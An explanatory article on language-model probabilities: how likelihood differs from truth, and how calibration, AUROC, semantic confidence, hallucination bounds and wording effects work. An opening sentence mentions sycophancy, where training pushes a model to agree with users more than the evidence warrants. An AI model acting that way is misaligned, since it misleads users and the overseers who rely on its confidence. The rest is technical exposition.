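# When the likelihood of a text and the likelihood that it is true come apart

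## What does a language model's probability measure?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text, and the probability it gives a sentence is different from the probability that the sentence is true. Given the opening of a sentence, it computes a probability for every word that could come next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT write answers by repeatedly picking one of these words. Because much of what people write is true, a program that predicts human writing will often give true sentences a higher probability than false ones. But it also gives high probability to stock phrases and to errors that many people repeat (imitative falsehoods), and some kinds of training push it to agree with the user more than the user's view warrants as evidence (sycophancy).

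The difference between how likely a text is and how likely it is to be true matters most where answers are hard to check. Confidence-based oversight uses a model's confidence to decide which of its outputs to accept, check or train on, so it works only as well as that confidence predicts whether those outputs are true.

Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) recount in *Language Models* that researchers thought for many years that a language model was useful only for judging fluency, and built such models into translation systems to make the output read more smoothly. They illustrate what changed with a sentence about the year in which the Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence. Both "1501" and "1776" complete it fluently, but only a model that has learned some history will give "1776" the higher probability, so past a certain point better prediction requires facts. The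 resulting probability combines fluency and factual knowledge in a single number, which doesn't show how much each contributed.

### From tokens to the probability of a text

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the size of a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. For each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example that starts with the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the program picks "all", it adds that word to the text and computes new probabilities for the next position, where "the" has 0.77.

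The chance that the text continues with "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a text of any length:

P(text | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The upright bar means "given", and the product is the sequence probability of the text. Strictly, the product needs one more factor, the probability that the text stops there, which *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) includes by using a special end-of-string symbol. Without that factor, the product is the probability that a text begins with these tokens.

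Every factor in the formula is normally below 1, so long texts have tiny probabilities even when each token is very likely. Fifty tokens at 0.9 each, for example, have a combined probability of about 0.005. Models in practice also give every token a probability above zero, as Serrano and colleagues note, so a falsehood can be less likely than another text but never impossible.

What the probabilities estimate depends on how developers trained the model. In the first stage, pretraining, a program goes through enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and at each token adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The resulting base model can already answer questions, though imperfectly, by predicting the text that follows them. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "Charles" is a likely word after the prompt "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" because the web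 is full of lists in which answers follow questions.

A post-trained model has gone through further stages. Instruction tuning continues the prediction exercise on a special collection of requests and good responses. Preference alignment then uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected by people or by another model, and makes the chosen kind more likely. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics, where the model receives a reward for getting the answer right. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot is using a post-trained model. Researchers can compare the stages directly where developers publish them all: *Represented but misread* (2026), for instance, uses *Represented but misread*|

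 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released a version after every stage.

### Three things a probability may stand for

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) uses a biased coin to show that a model's probability can measure different things. Suppose a model assigns a probability to "heads" for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. That probability might estimate how often writers put "heads" in such a sentence, how likely the coin is to land heads, or which answer is best to give. The correct value is different for each of these.

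Pretraining teaches a language model how frequently text occurs. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave several open models 50 variants of prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and measured the probabilities of heads and tails. All the models leaned towards heads. When the prompt stated how biased the coin was, the base models largely ignored it and still gave heads roughly 60–80%. Such a model looks accurate for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time but is badly wrong for one that lands heads 20% of the time, because it gives much the same answer for both. Post-trained versions did somewhat better but still leaned towards heads.

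Someone who wants to call the 60% coin correctly as often as possible should call heads every time, and will be right 60% of the time. Calling heads on only 60% of the flips gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Training that rewards correct answers therefore favours a model that puts nearly all its probability on "heads", so a probability of 0.99 is not necessarily a fault. Wagner and Abend argue on this ground that much of the overconfidence researchers report in post-trained models is a category error, because the probability of giving an answer was never supposed to equal the probability that the answer is correct.

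They recommend asking the model for the probability directly. The most accurate answer to "How likely is heads?" is "60%", so the pressure to give the best answer now favours the correct number.

The argument is sound about what each kind of training favours, but it leaves open how closely actual models fit it. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps a post-trained model close to its earlier probabilities, so the model rarely puts all its probability on one answer. Token probabilities may also be good evidence of correctness even though they were never meant to estimate it, and this has to be tested by measurement. Asking a model to write out a probability does not guarantee a good figure either, and Wagner and Abend concede that these stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated.

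A model may be able to describe a biased coin but not simulate its flips accurately. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B to produce ones and zeros at 101 different stated probabilities, 100 times each. When the prompt gave only the chance of a one, the share of ones differed from the stated probability by about 25 percentage points on average. The best alternative phrasing reduced the gap to about 12 points by giving the chances of both outcomes, although this added no information. The paper also points out a problem with reading token probabilities from models that reason in writing before they answer. The probability of the answer is then conditional on the reasoning. If the reasoning ends in "so it must be heads", the word "heads" will follow with near certainty, even if the earlier steps are weak.

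### The message and its wording

Even if one keeps to the frequency of texts, a sentence can be likely for more than one reason. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, separate the message a writer wants to express from the grammatical success of the sentence that expresses it. In their framework the probability of a string s sums over possible messages m and over whether the writer follows the grammar (g):

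P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

A language model can give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a grammatical one if the ungrammatical sentence has a more likely message. For example, GPT-2, a small, early language model, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about several moons.

Hu and colleagues treat the choice between two correct wordings as part of the message, which keeps their mathematics simple. For questions of truth it helps to pull the two apart, since "Bats are blind" and "Bats lack the faculty of sight" are true or false together. Leaving grammar aside, and supposing that each sentence has only one meaning, their formula then becomes:

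P(sentence) = P(message) × P(wording | message)

A true message, that bats can see, can appear in unusual wording, such as "Bats possess functional eyesight", and a false one in stock wording, such as "Bats are blind".

| | True sentence | False sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the message | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Probability of the wording, given the message | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the sentence | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

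The false sentence's message is one-fifth as likely as the true one's, but its wording is fifty times as likely, so the sentence as a whole is ten times as likely. If the true message had appeared in equally common wording, its sentence would have had a probability of 0.0005, five times that of the false sentence.

One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings that share a meaning. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a model assessing a patient. Under one prompt, the model assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". Under a reworded prompt with the same information, it assigns them 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the urgent meaning has a total probability of 0.60 both times. Grouping wordings by meaning is harder when answers are freer. Wagner and Abend,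 for example, ask which outcome a string like "probably heads" should count towards.

Adding up the probabilities of different wordings gives the probability of the message, but this is still the chance that someone expresses it rather than that it is true. People rarely write down what everybody knows. For example, Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Dixon therefore adds a step that uses cases with known probabilities to convert the probabilities of language into probabilities of the patient's condition. In his illustration, a 0.60 probability of urgent language might become a 0.51 probability that the case is urgent.

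Researchers can also design the comparison so that wording matters less. To test grammar, Hu and colleagues recommend pairs of sentences that share a message and differ in one error. A test of truth instead needs pairs that share their wording but differ in message, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Comparing the probabilities of these two sentences removes most of the effect of wording, but not the effect of how common the mistake is.

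### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model gives each of its answers a confidence score, by any method. The score can be good in two separate ways.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers with 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual measure of failure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

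ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Zero is perfect. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences without pairing them, none of their probability-based scores got above 0.75 at telling the two groups apart.

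An example with ten answers, six right and four wrong, shows that the two virtues are independent. We rate each answer with two different scores.

| | Six right answers | Four wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.60 each | 0.60 each | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score B | 0.99 each | 0.94 each | 0.37 | 1 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the answers it rates at 0.60 are right, but it doesn't help identify which ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this degenerate case. Score B ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so a cut-off at 0.97 would separate them. But its average confidence is 0.97 when only 60% of the answers are right, so a person who took the scores at face value would expect nearly all ten answers to be right.

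The ECE of 0.37 is calculated with ten bins of equal width, which put both of Score B's values in the same bin. With twenty bins, the number that *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) uses, the two values fall into separate bins and the ECE rises to 0.38. The difference is small here, but ECEs are only comparable when they use the same bins.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, a measure of ranking, because the confidence models state is often on the wrong scale but may still rank answers well. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that a ranking is less useful in deployment, where people need the numbers themselves to be meaningful. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Anyone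 with enough answers marked right or wrong can rescale Score B, turning 0.99 into something near 1 and 0.94 into something near 0, without changing its ranking. Rescaling cannot help Score A, because it gives every answer the same value. But marked answers are scarce precisely where the overseer cannot tell right from wrong.

### Five sources of a confidence score

Most research on whether models' confidence tracks truth draws on five measures. Sequence probability is the product of token probabilities described above, over the whole answer. Semantic confidence is the share of a model's sampled answers that have the most common meaning, however they are worded. P(True) is the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether a claim or answer is true. Stated confidence is the degree of certainty a model writes out, such as "80%" or "fairly sure". A probe is a small classifier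 that researchers train to detect a property, such as truth, from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text.

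## When does a model's probability match its chance of being right?

Researchers first found good calibration on multiple-choice questions, where wording hardly matters. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, had found that three early models, T5, BART and GPT-2, were poorly calibrated on question answering. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They labelled the possible answers with letters, such as "(A) Barack Obama" and "(B) George Washington", and measured the probability the models gave each letter.

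In this format each answer is a single token, so a model does not divide its probability between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, even on logic questions that were hard for them. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But across the tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration.

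Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, however, when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", and even the largest model gave the new option too little probability. This may be partly due to the phrase itself. Another possible explanation is that the models were good at comparing listed answers but not at judging each one alone, though the largest model was also well calibrated when the prompt offered one answer and asked whether it was true or false, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

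Kadavath and colleagues also tested a post-trained model, which at first looked badly calibrated. They largely fixed this by changing the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. They used T = 2.5, which turns a 99% to 1% split between two options into roughly 86% to 14%. The same setting worked on three tests, but they warned that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

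### Grouping answers by meaning

Most questions do not come with lettered options, so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured semantic confidence on open questions. They put five solved examples in the prompt and sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For mathematics, they usually compared the final results directly. For other questions, a second language model shortened each answer and judged which ones meant the same thing.

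Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France 50 times, and 35 of the answers mean Paris, whether they read "Paris" or "It's Paris". Paris counts as the model's answer, with a semantic confidence of 70%. Calibration here compares this confidence with how often the most common answer is right.

Pretraining never asks for this directly, since it only adjusts the probabilities of tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why it could happen anyway. Pretraining minimises a loss, the average of −log P(text) over the training texts, so a model does better by giving higher probability to the text that actually comes next. Imagine a model that is 70% confident on some group of questions but only 60% accurate. Its loss would fall if it lowered the total probability of all wordings of its favourite answer from 0.7 to 0.6 and raised the rest from 0.3 to 0.4. With natural logarithms, the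 average change per question is:

−[0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.3)] ≈ −0.023

The gain is small, but the model can make it without learning anything new about the world. If training finds easy gains like this, it should close a gap between 70% and 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment of its confidence would lower its loss.

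What they cannot fully prove is that training finds the adjustment. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can only make "Paris" less likely as an answer by changing the probabilities of individual tokens, starting with the first. The required change is:

new P(token) ∝ old P(token) × [1 + (k − 1) × g]

Here ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to sum to 1. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of the favourite answer by k, and g is the chance that the text will give that answer if this token comes next. Lowering the favourite answer's probability from 70% to 60% takes a k of about 0.64. If a first token makes Paris certain to be the answer, its g is 1 and its weight is multiplied by 0.64. If Paris can't be the answer after that token, its g is 0 and its weight stays the same. "The" could begin several answers, so its multiplier is between 0.64 and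 1.

The adjustment is therefore easy for a model that can predict, before generating any text, how likely it is to give each answer, even if it can't identify the right one. Nakkiran and colleagues prove weaker versions of the remaining steps and rely on experiments to support the argument as a whole.

### Base models, post-trained models and reasoning

They drew three predictions from this argument. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Reinforcement learning and preference training can break calibration, because they replace the pretraining loss with another goal. Step-by-step reasoning can break it too, because the model can't predict its answer before it works through the steps.

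The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The factual questions came from TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. The math problems came from GSM8K, which is school-level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly competition-level. The prompts asked for a word or short phrase, a full sentence or, for the math problems only, written reasoning followed by an answer.

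Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters, which were wrong more often but also less confident. Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between accuracy and calibration error among these models, so semantic confidence did not show the improvement with size that others had seen on multiple-choice questions.

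Three sizes of Qwen3 show how much calibration depends on the type of model and the style of answer. The figures are expected calibration errors (ECE) on OpenMathInstruct-2, computed by smoothing over nearby confidence values instead of sorting them into bins.

| Qwen3 model | Base, short answer | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Post-trained, sentence | Post-trained, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
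| 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The errors were even higher for the post-trained models' short answers, at 0.94 to 0.95. These figures deserve less weight because they exclude overlong replies, which the researchers discarded. Qwen models often wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for a short answer.

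A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B helps to separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. The first was the base model, the second was trained to imitate good responses, and the third had also gone through direct preference optimisation, a form of preference alignment. The third was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the theory, since training by imitation keeps the pretraining loss and preference optimisation does not, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

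Reasoning upsets calibration for a different reason. If a problem takes ten lines of working, the final answer depends on lines the model has not yet written when it picks its first token. The model then has no good estimate of g, so it can no longer easily learn the adjustment that would have corrected its confidence. Reasoning harms calibration for the same reason it is useful, which is that it reaches answers the model could not have produced at once.

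Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation on GSM8K. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models and each of the three answer styles, they trained a small add-on to produce the model's eventual answers straight from the question, in the same proportions as the full model. Where the add-on succeeded, the original model was well calibrated. The add-on did badly, and calibration was poor, when the models reasoned and when the smallest one answered in sentences. Fifteen results from one family of models cannot settle whether the explanation is right, but the test needs no marked answers, so one could run it on questions whose answers nobody can check.

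The base models that reasoned were underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong answers. The most common answer is right, but its semantic confidence is 60%. If this happens on most problems, the model's accuracy is nearly perfect but its confidence is much lower.

Among the post-trained models in the table, by contrast, reasoning cut calibration error from about 0.5 to between 0.10 and 0.15. Much of this drop probably comes from greater accuracy. A model that is always 100% confident has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, so its calibration error falls whenever it gets more answers right.

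The natural calibration of base models is therefore of limited use to people who consult chatbots, which are post-trained and often reason before they answer. Developers may be able to restore some of that calibration through training. For example, *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward that encourages a model's sampled answers to agree more when they are correct than when they are wrong.

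### Likelier answers, across questions and within one

Semantic confidence requires many answers to the same question, but sequence probability can be computed from one. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) studied how sequence probability relates to correctness in seven base and seven post-trained models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. They used up to 500 questions from each of six benchmarks.

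They first compared answers to different questions. For each model and benchmark, they sorted the answers by log probability, split them into ten equal groups, and correlated each group's average log probability with its share of correct answers. On MATH500 (mathematics problems), the correlation was strongly positive for both base and post-trained models, and nearly perfect for the Qwen3 8B base model. That model's correlations were positive but weaker on GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (here algebra, anatomy and astronomy), MedQA (medical exams) and HumanEval (programming). Across all the benchmarks, the post-trained models had mostly positive correlations, while the base models' correlations varied more.

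The exception was IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions, for example about its format. Base models had negative, often large, correlations, so their more likely responses were more often wrong. Post-trained models had small positive correlations. Zenn and Geiping suggest that base models may have been trained on too little text in which someone follows instructions, or may not distinguish likely responses that follow the instructions from likely ones that break them. The second suggestion fits the pretraining objective, since an ordinary continuation can be very likely and still ignore an unusual request.

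Probability can correlate almost perfectly with accuracy across groups of answers and still be a poor guide to whether a single answer is right. If accuracy rose in equal steps from 60% in the least likely group to 70% in the most likely, and probability also rose in equal steps, the correlation would be 1. But using the groups to tell right answers from wrong ones would give an AUROC of only about 0.54, barely better than chance. The correlations show that likelier answers are right more often, but not that a probability cut-off would catch most errors.

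The relationship between sequence probability and correctness was also stronger where models were more accurate. Across all benchmarks and methods, the correlation between accuracy and the strength of this relationship was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained models. Sequence probability therefore tends to be least informative on tasks that a model does badly, where a warning would be most useful.

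Zenn and Geiping then compared 32 answers to the same question. The correlations were spread evenly around zero, and their average was positive only on MATH500. They were more positive for questions that the model usually got right. As a result, self-consistency, a method that samples several answers and takes a majority vote, often did worse when likelier answers got more weight than when all answers counted equally.

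The two findings are compatible if sequence probability partly reflects how hard a question is. A model may give high probabilities to its answers to easy questions, most of them right, and low probabilities to its answers to hard questions, many of them wrong. Comparing probabilities across questions would then identify the easy questions. Answers to a single question share the same difficulty, so their probabilities may differ mostly because of wording or the route taken to the answer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not establish it.

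Finally, Zenn and Geiping compared eight decoding methods, the procedures that turn a model's probabilities into a text. Many favour likely text, for example by lowering the temperature or by sampling 32 answers and keeping the most probable. Moving a method's settings towards likelier text lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it. No method reliably beat plain sampling at a low temperature, even when the researchers picked that method's best setting after seeing the results. Training models on their own high-probability answers often helped on MATH500 but had mixed effects elsewhere.

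Zenn and Geiping were surprised that sequence probability was a more consistent guide to correctness in post-trained models than in base models, which have the better reputation for calibration. Their results do not really conflict with those of Nakkiran and colleagues. Zenn and Geiping used step-by-step reasoning prompts for four of the six benchmarks, and such reasoning also upset the calibration of base models in the earlier study. In addition, Zenn and Geiping tested only whether sequence probability rises with correctness, while Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether semantic confidence equals accuracy.

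### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

Even a perfectly calibrated model can say many false things. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain assumptions, such a model has to do so even if its training text contains no errors. Their definition of calibration compares the probability of a statement with how often it occurs in text, regardless of wording. The result concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday.

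As another example, suppose the training text contains ten true statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two give the birthdays of two private individuals. We can estimate the probability that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new by hiding one of the ten at random and checking whether the other nine mention the same person. In two cases out of ten they do not, so the estimate is 20%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of observations that occur exactly once as the probability of seeing something new. Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate, but it becomes more accurate as the number grows.

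A model that only repeated the ten statements would never say anything false. But it would give them a total probability of 100%, when they will make up only about 80% of future statements, so it would be miscalibrated. A calibrated model has to put about 20% of its probability on birthdays that are not in its training text. Each of these people has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and nothing in the text favours the right one. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements. In outline, the theorem is:

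share of false statements ≥ share of training statements seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their bound for arbitrary facts, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2 ÷ W − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question appears only once with an actual answer. W is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20%, W is 364 and N is 100 million, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model can get close to this rate, so the bound is nearly as strong as it could be.

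Even for people it has no information on, a calibrated model outputs "I don't know" only as often as the phrase appears in similar training text. People who write about someone's birthday usually know the date, so the phrase is rare there. Pretraining also keeps δ small, for much the same reason that it produces semantic calibration. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above a certain threshold, rescaling their probabilities would lower its loss.

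A language model need not produce these falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It makes no errors, but it is far from calibrated in their sense because its replies do not match the frequencies of ordinary text. Post-training can also reduce falsehoods by giving up some calibration.

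The argument also doesn't cover every kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times or follow a rule, as in arithmetic. Since most publications are listed in several places, invented references need another explanation, such as a model's limited capacity to store titles. The theorem also depends on assumptions about statements missing from the training text, roughly that none is much more likely than the rest. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without one of these assumptions, the original bound is uninformative once the training text is large enough.

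This theorem is consistent with the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues measured. If someone asked an ideally calibrated base model 50 times for a stranger's birthday, the answers would be scattered over the year, and the most common date would have a semantic confidence of only a few per cent. Each reply would look like a plain statement of fact, so a reader would see the uncertainty only by comparing several. Kalai and colleagues saw something similar when they asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times. They requested an answer only if it knew the date, and got three different dates, all wrong.

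### Calibrated on which questions?

Calibration is an average over a set of questions, so a model can be calibrated on the whole set but not on part of it. For example, a model might answer 100 questions with 70% confidence in each answer, and get 90% of one half right and 50% of the other. It is calibrated on the full set, but a person who asks only the harder questions will find it overconfident by 20 percentage points.

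Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model should be calibrated on two sets of questions separately when it can predict its own answers and easily identify which set a question belongs to. Trivia and mathematics are easy to tell apart, which may be why the same base models were well calibrated on both. This argument gives no reason to expect calibration on a subset that the model cannot identify, or on questions unlike the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, though Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration there when the prompt listed the possible answers.

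A model trained to predict its own accuracy can still be miscalibrated on tasks it wasn't trained on. Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model on trivia questions to estimate, before answering, the probability that it would be right. On new trivia questions, the estimates were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. On LAMBADA, a test of completing stories, they were uniformly too low and had an AUROC of 0.61. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training raised the AUROC on LAMBADA to 0.85. The researchers also tested the estimates on GSM8K, which they had left out of both rounds of training. The broader training improved calibration there, but the estimates went from mostly too low to too high.

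## How do wording, length and familiarity change likelihood without changing truth?

A model can give a wrong answer a higher probability than a right one because there are more ways to phrase the right one. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water. The options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A language model spreads its probability over every text it could write, so some of the probability that could go to "whirlpool bath" goes instead to "bathtub" and "a bathtub", which would also be good answers but aren't on the list.

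Suppose the model gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.40, "a bathtub" 0.15, "whirlpool bath" 0.02 and "puddle" 0.03. The three answers that name a bath total 0.57, 19 times the probability of "puddle". But a program that compares only the listed options, which include "whirlpool bath" but not "bathtub", will pick "puddle". Something similar happened when Holtzman and colleagues asked GPT-3, a large early model, for the most populous nation in North America. It gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "U.S. of A." a lower one.

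They corrected for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a generic prompt such as "the answer is:", which lowers the scores of phrases that are common anyway. On 16 test sets, the corrected score came first or tied for first 62% to 87% of the time, depending on model size.

To check that competing wordings were the cause, the researchers reversed a set of questions about causes and effects. In one question, GPT-3 had to complete "The bar closed because" with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM", and it gave "it was crowded" a higher probability. In the reversed version, the researchers put each reason first and measured the probability of the same ending, "the bar closed". GPT-3 then favoured 3 AM. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" made the original completion about 55 times less likely but hardly changed the probability of "the bar closed" in the reversed version.

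The example is clear, but the overall results are weaker evidence than Holtzman and colleagues suggest. If competition between wordings caused most of the errors, raw probabilities should have been more accurate on the reversed questions. But accuracy rose for four of the eight model sizes, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest, where it went from 85.2% to 83.6%.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when this competition could change an answer at all. It can't do so if:

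1 − total probability of the listed options < P(top option) − P(second option)

For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other texts. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the word and its synonyms would total only 0.45.

Listing the options in the prompt, each with a letter, brought their total probability close to 1 in all six models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested. For instruction-tuned models that also saw two solved examples, competition between wordings could have changed no more than 5% of the answers. Dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a generic prompt usually made the strongest models less accurate. So in multiple-choice tests, the problem largely disappears once a model can follow the format, but it remains when a model answers in its own words, because even a better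 model can phrase the same truth in many ways.

The wording a model favours can differ from the wording people use most. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compares AI text with paraphrases made by translating it into another language and back. Text from most of the leading models contained rarer word sequences than its paraphrases did. Within the Olmo family, this difference grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model and again to the reasoning model. Post-training therefore seems to give models their own style, and a model can assign a sentence a high likelihood because it fits that style.

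### Length and the likeliest text

Adding a true detail to a true answer makes the text less likely, because every extra token lowers its probability. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.8, and each of the six tokens in ", which lies on the Seine" has a probability of 0.6, the longer answer has a probability of about 0.04.

Length normalisation replaces the product with an average. The usual version adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities and divides by the number of tokens:

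score = (1 ÷ n) × Σ log P(token)

Converted back from logarithms, the average is 0.80 for "Paris" and 0.63 for the longer answer, a much smaller gap. But averaging lets predictable words offset an improbable one. Suppose a model gives the wrong city a probability of 0.1 and each of the next eight tokens 0.95. The false answer then averages 0.74, higher than the true sentence about Paris and the Seine.

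Holtzman and colleagues offer two reasons why length normalisation often works anyway. First, models may give slightly too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, which penalises long texts more. Second, most tokens are about equally frequent, so a phrase with more tokens tends to be rarer, and dividing by length partly corrects for this.

No scoring method was best on all three multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on each when researchers picked the option with the highest score.

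| Benchmark | Raw probability | Average per token | Divided by generic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |

The same model's accuracy on HellaSwag and OpenBookQA varies by more than 20 percentage points across the columns. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that raw probability does well on ARC Easy because many of its right answers are stock phrases. HellaSwag's wrong options came from GPT-2 and are often strange in themselves, so it helps to measure how natural each option sounds. In both cases, a scoring method can do well because of how the options were written.

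Likely answers are often right, but searching for the single most likely text can produce an unrepresentative one, with the most predictable choice at every point. The same is true of flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are so many of those mixed sequences that a real series of flips will almost certainly look like one of them.

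The most likely reply can also be too short. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending its reply before writing anything, the empty reply is more likely than any particular 50-token reply in which each token has a probability of 0.8. The 50-token reply has a probability of about 1 in 70,000.

Programs usually look for likely texts with beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps only the best few at each step. Zenn and Geiping cite earlier findings that beam search often produces repetitive text and that quality falls as it keeps more partial texts. In their experiments, beam search often gave less accurate answers than low-temperature sampling. Its answers were also less probable, perhaps because the program normalised for length, so this result is little evidence about the most likely text itself.

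Adding tokens to a text lowers its likelihood even under a more capable model, because each token multiplies the likelihood by a number below 1. The effect is smaller when the model is nearly certain of each token, since multiplying by 0.99 changes little.

### Familiar answers to fixed tasks

Familiarity can affect which answer a model gives even when the prompt fully determines the right one. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding it doesn't require knowing which messages are common. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode sentences with a shift of 13. It got 51% right when the hidden sentence was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. When asked to reverse a list of words, it got 97% right when the correct output was likely and 53% when it was unlikely.

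They explain this with Bayes' rule, which combines evidence with prior expectation:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

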